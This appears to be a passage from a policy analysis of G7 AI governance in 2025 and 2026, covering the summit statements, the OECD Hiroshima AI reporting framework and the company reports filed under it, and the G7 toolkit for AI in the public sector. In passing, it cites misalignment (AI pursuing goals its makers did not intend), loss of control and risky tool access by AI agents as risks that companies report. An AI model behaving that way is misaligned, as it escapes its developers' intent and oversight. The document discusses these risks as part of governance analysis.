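In June 2025, at Kananaskis, Alberta, the G7 leaders issued a separate statement on AI, "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025). Kirton counted 47 commitments in it and found that the leaders recognised any risk in only eight, compared with 21 of 24 at Canada's previous summit, in 2018. He describes the change as a deliberate shift towards AI's rewards.

Most of the statement was about getting governments and small firms to use AI, and finding the energy to run it. Canada started a "Grand Challenge" on AI in government, and the G7 leaders created a network of officials to share tools that worked. The leaders also gave ministers until the end of the year to write a work plan on AI and energy. The ministers delivered it in Toronto in October, so assigning a task to a specific group again produced a document on time.

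Much of the Kananaskis statement built on Apulia. The leaders recalled their 2024 promises on small firms and decent work, and based their plan for small firms on the report that Italy had commissioned. They also wanted to use the results of the Hiroshima AI Process to build trust, including by supporting reporting frameworks, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*. However, the standard adjectives for the AI they wanted changed from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" at Apulia to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" at Kananaskis.

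France's G7 presidency gave AI less attention in the leaders' texts but more in their meetings. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026) lists nine texts that the leaders adopted at Evian in June 2026, and none was about AI alone. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session.

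On 12 June, days before the summit, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, and the company shut them down worldwide. This showed the other members that Washington could cut off technology their economies were coming to depend on. Access to advanced systems became a main topic of the talks, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

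In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders went further than at Apulia in one respect, by responding directly to the rapid progress of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. However, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors only to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors and technology companies, and the G7's cyber experts only to share more information.

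The phrase "impartial evaluations and common standards" comes from the G7 leaders' call on protecting children online, where the stated purpose is to evaluate the "impact on minors' safety". Bitter overstates this as a broader agreement on assessing AI models. The leaders did not agree to common tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

Macron wanted to go further. He told reporters that frontier models needed better regulation and that the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies could set common standards. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. His account is evidence of what he hoped to achieve, but the leaders included no such commitment in their statement on growth or their call on children.

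Those two texts also mention neither the Hiroshima AI Process nor the AI Hub. Ministers, however, continued Italy's projects. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 digital ministers praised the reporting framework, promised further work through the hub, and drew on Italy's report to help small firms. They used the newer adjectives, "secure, responsible and trustworthy", but also warned that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks and develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The leaders had not mentioned these dangers in the AI section of their Apulia communiqué.

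## Butti's October 2024 meeting and the company reports that followed

The reporting framework that the G7's digital ministers praised in May 2026 began two years earlier as a draft questionnaire. After the Trento declaration committed the governments to monitoring, officials in the G7's Digital and Technology Working Group asked the OECD to work out how to do it. The OECD drafted the questionnaire with advice from companies, academics and civil society groups, and tested it on volunteers in the summer of 2024.

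### The pilot

Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the pilot, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. None came from Italy or France. The pilot closed on 6 September. The Italian presidency's overview dates its start to 9 July, but the OECD, which ran it, and the ministers in October both gave 19 July.

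The questions in the pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the Code's 11 actions. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that participants thought the draft covered the subject well and could become an international standard for reporting, but found it tiresome to fill in. Fourteen of the 20 wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and twelve asked for clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.

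Nine participants asked for explanations of key terms, including "advanced AI systems" and "significant incidents". If one company counts only disasters as significant and another counts every serious malfunction, nobody can compare their answers about incidents.

Six participants asked how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of them worried about revealing commercial secrets. The G7 members kept the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid. But in the final system, the OECD publishes every answer and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential.

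### Cernobbio, 15 October 2024

Butti and the other digital ministers discussed the pilot at Cernobbio but did not finish the framework. In their joint statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), they aimed to "advance" it by the end of the year. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation went further and announced the same day that the framework would be "finalised" in the remaining months of the presidency. The ministers also wrote that they "look forward to continuing to work towards developing" a brand.

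Officials still had to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, shorten it, build an online form and propose the brand. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, five weeks after Italy's term ended.

The delay did little harm because the OECD continued the work regardless of who held the presidency. In *The G7 and AI Governance*, a paper for the IAI, Maremonti (2024) argued that organisations such as the OECD can provide continuity between presidencies. The framework supports this argument, since the OECD launched it under Canada's presidency and revised it under France's. Maremonti also called the pilot a milestone towards making AI principles enforceable. That claim is much harder to accept because neither the pilot nor the final framework gave anyone the power to make a company follow the Code.

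Italy did complete its projects on digital government: the toolkit, the compendium of digital services and the comparison of approaches to digital identity.

### The toolkit for AI in government

The G7 leaders had welcomed the toolkit in June, four months before its release. The finished document, OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), is a guide of about 90 pages for policymakers and senior officials. It has three main parts:

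- National AI strategies, the bodies that coordinate them, and safeguards such as rules on automated decisions.
- Examples of AI in use, common obstacles such as poor data and a shortage of skills, and policies that might help.
- The stages of a project, from defining the problem through a prototype and a pilot to wider use, with monitoring and consultation throughout.

The examples, which include Italian software that sorts certified email, France's Albert system and American efforts to stop cheque fraud, are the most practical part. Much of the general advice, such as setting clear objectives and overcoming divisions between departments, is sensible but unsurprising. The OECD and UNESCO also warned that in some areas AI's risks to privacy or equal treatment may outweigh its benefits, which is useful for officials under pressure to adopt it.

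The Italian presidency sent G7 members a questionnaire in April 2024 to gather material for the toolkit. Most of the 21 questions were multiple-choice or ranking questions, and most required supporting evidence. The OECD and UNESCO combined the replies with their own research. Because the toolkit relies heavily on what governments reported about themselves, it is more reliable as a record of what they were trying than as evidence of what worked.

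Italy also restored some of the language on ethics that had been dropped from the toolkit's description at Trento. The ministers at Cernobbio wrote that the toolkit took "ethical considerations" into account, and the toolkit itself included UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical impact of an AI system.

Tech7 (2024), which represents the technology industry at the G7, supported the toolkit but thought it "could have benefited from more consistent input from the industry". Companies know their systems' limits and could have helped officials avoid unrealistic projects. But they also sell those systems to governments, so there was good reason to keep some distance from them when writing advice on whether to buy the systems.

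Evidence that governments use the toolkit is scarce. At Cernobbio, the ministers asked the OECD to promote the digital identity study outside the G7 and report back on the follow-up, but they made no such request about the toolkit. Canada's 2025 challenge on AI in government shows that the G7 stayed interested in the subject, but not that officials were following the toolkit.

### The first 25 reports

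When the OECD launched the reporting framework, 13 companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all 13 did so in 2025. Twelve were among the 19 organisations in the first batch of reports, which the OECD published in April and announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Amazon's report followed on 31 October, more than six months after the first-round deadline.

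By the end of December there were 25 reports, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from Italy, France or the United Kingdom.

Not all the participants were companies at the forefront of AI. The OECD defined "advanced AI systems" so broadly that the term covers almost any AI, and both OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed reports.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's analysis of the reports, covered 20 of them and appeared on 25 September 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page incorrectly says that 25 were analysed that year. The OECD published the last five between October and December, after the analysis had appeared.

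### What organisations are asked, and what they answer

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The table lists each section's subject with typical answers from the first 20 reports, which the OECD summarised in *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

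| Section | What organisations describe | Typical answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | How they find, test for and evaluate risks | Simulated attacks on their own systems, AI-assisted testing and expert judgement |
| Managing risks and security | How they handle security flaws and privacy incidents | Gradual release, filtered training data, checks on outputs and attempts to break in |
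| Transparency | Whether they publish what systems can do and where they fail | Public documents from consumer companies; mostly contracts from firms that supply businesses |
| Governance and incidents | Who is responsible and what happens when something goes wrong | Special committees, board oversight and response plans |
| Marking AI content | How users learn that AI made something | Notices to users; watermarks mainly at larger firms |
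| Safety research | What they study and pay for | Work on cybersecurity, bias and fairness |
| Wider benefits | How they help society gain from AI | Projects in health, education, accessibility and climate |

In their answers on risk, organisations developing highly capable models reported that they had set capability thresholds. The G7 leaders had not set any at Apulia, so companies decided for themselves how dangerous a model must be before they act. The reports at least make it possible to ask them why they chose those thresholds.

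The reports were hard to compare, however. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of them, which ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied on references to their own earlier answers, so the OECD had evidently not removed all the repetition that participants had complained about in the pilot.

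In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the legal news service MLex, Hersey (2025) also blamed the loose format for part of the variation, and noted how much weight organisations gave to EU legislation in explaining how they govern AI. The ministers at Trento had wanted monitoring to show the Code's effect, but a company that tests its models because of EU law or other public commitments can describe the same tests in its report. The reports therefore cannot show that the Code led organisations to do what they say they do.

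### What an unverified report is worth

Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The organisation must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, but the OECD "will not assess or verify the substance", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

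An organisation qualifies for the brand by committing to the Code and completing the questionnaire. Its name, logo and report then appear on the OECD's website. The OECD states that this neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code. A careless company that writes a good report can qualify as easily as a careful one, and customers could easily mistake the brand for a seal of approval.

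The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted contrary to its report, which is the closest thing to a penalty in the system. But the OECD does not examine the substance of the reports, so an employee, journalist or regulator would usually have to expose the discrepancy first. Publishing the reports makes this easier because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a specific written statement.

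Defenders of voluntary reporting have emphasised other benefits. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued that common reference points can spread good practice and reduce differences between national rules, according to the OECD (2025). In the same announcement, Microsoft's Amanda Craig said the framework could streamline reporting. Salesforce has also promoted the framework as a way to reduce fragmentation, according to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. The OECD runs the scheme and both companies take part in it, so their support is unsurprising. A single form saves companies work, but it benefits the public only if the answers are informative.

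The better argument for reporting is that it helps companies internally. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This benefit does not depend on outside checks, since a company that discovers while answering that nobody is in charge of incidents can fix the problem before publishing anything. However, the evidence comes from organisations that volunteered, which were probably among the most willing to find the exercise useful.

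Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, saying it could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. A company that admits to a failure might indeed score below one that stays silent. But the OECD created the framework partly so that outsiders could compare companies. The OECD could, for example, publish which organisations use external testers without giving anyone an overall score.

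Some critics think voluntary reporting is inadequate however well the OECD designs it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in the Hiroshima Process's community of partners, welcomed the first reports in June 2025 but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page quotes the group's argument that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

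In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) called the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", but also an initial attempt at a common standard. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. Even so, the results show why the choice of questions matters, because companies left to choose their own topics may pass over the risks they are best placed to address.

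Saeri and colleagues therefore want companies to state which risks they face and which safeguards address each one. They compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which began as a mixture of voluntary disclosures, gained a common format and later became compulsory in some countries. According to research they cite, listed companies in Britain cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the country required them to report those emissions. If AI reporting follows the same path, the OECD's framework could be valuable as a draft for later law. But the British result is evidence for compulsory reporting and gives little reason to expect the same from a voluntary scheme.

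### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

In December 2025, the G7's ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP. After another pilot, the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 at an industry event held alongside the digital ministers' meeting in Paris (OECD, 2026).

The new form distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build applications or use other companies' systems, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations. The boxes make it easy to count how many organisations report a practice, but they also make it easy for an organisation to claim one.

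More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 when it was launched. By late November, the OECD listed 35 reports from 2026, about 20 of them from these organisations. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but not yet filed, though they still can because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges, but the OECD published its second report on 2 October. Google also appears to have filed again, because the list includes an unnamed American report, and the entry that matches Google's April 2025 report is unnamed too. Meta, which signed the industry's Trento AI Declaration in 2024, is not on the list for either year.

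Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had produced none in the first round. France held the presidency and hosted the launch, so local recruitment probably explains much of the increase. Italy's presidency had no comparable effect at home, since none of the 60 reports from the two years came from an organisation listed as Italian.

The OECD planned to base its next full review on reports filed by 1 September 2026. It has since extended the date to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and has begun to publish early findings from the 31 reports filed between June and September.

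OECD's *Governing agentic AI* says that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, and that 20 of those reported specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This matters because an agent that seems safe in isolation may cause harm once it can send emails or change files.

One very small firm said it examines which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action". A customer can tell from this that the firm is asking a sensible question, but to judge whether the check works, they would also need to know what it found and whether it has ever led the firm to reject a product.

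Sixteen of the first 25 organisations, counting Google, have now filed twice, so the OECD can begin to track changes in their reported practices. Some differences will reflect the new questions rather than new behaviour.
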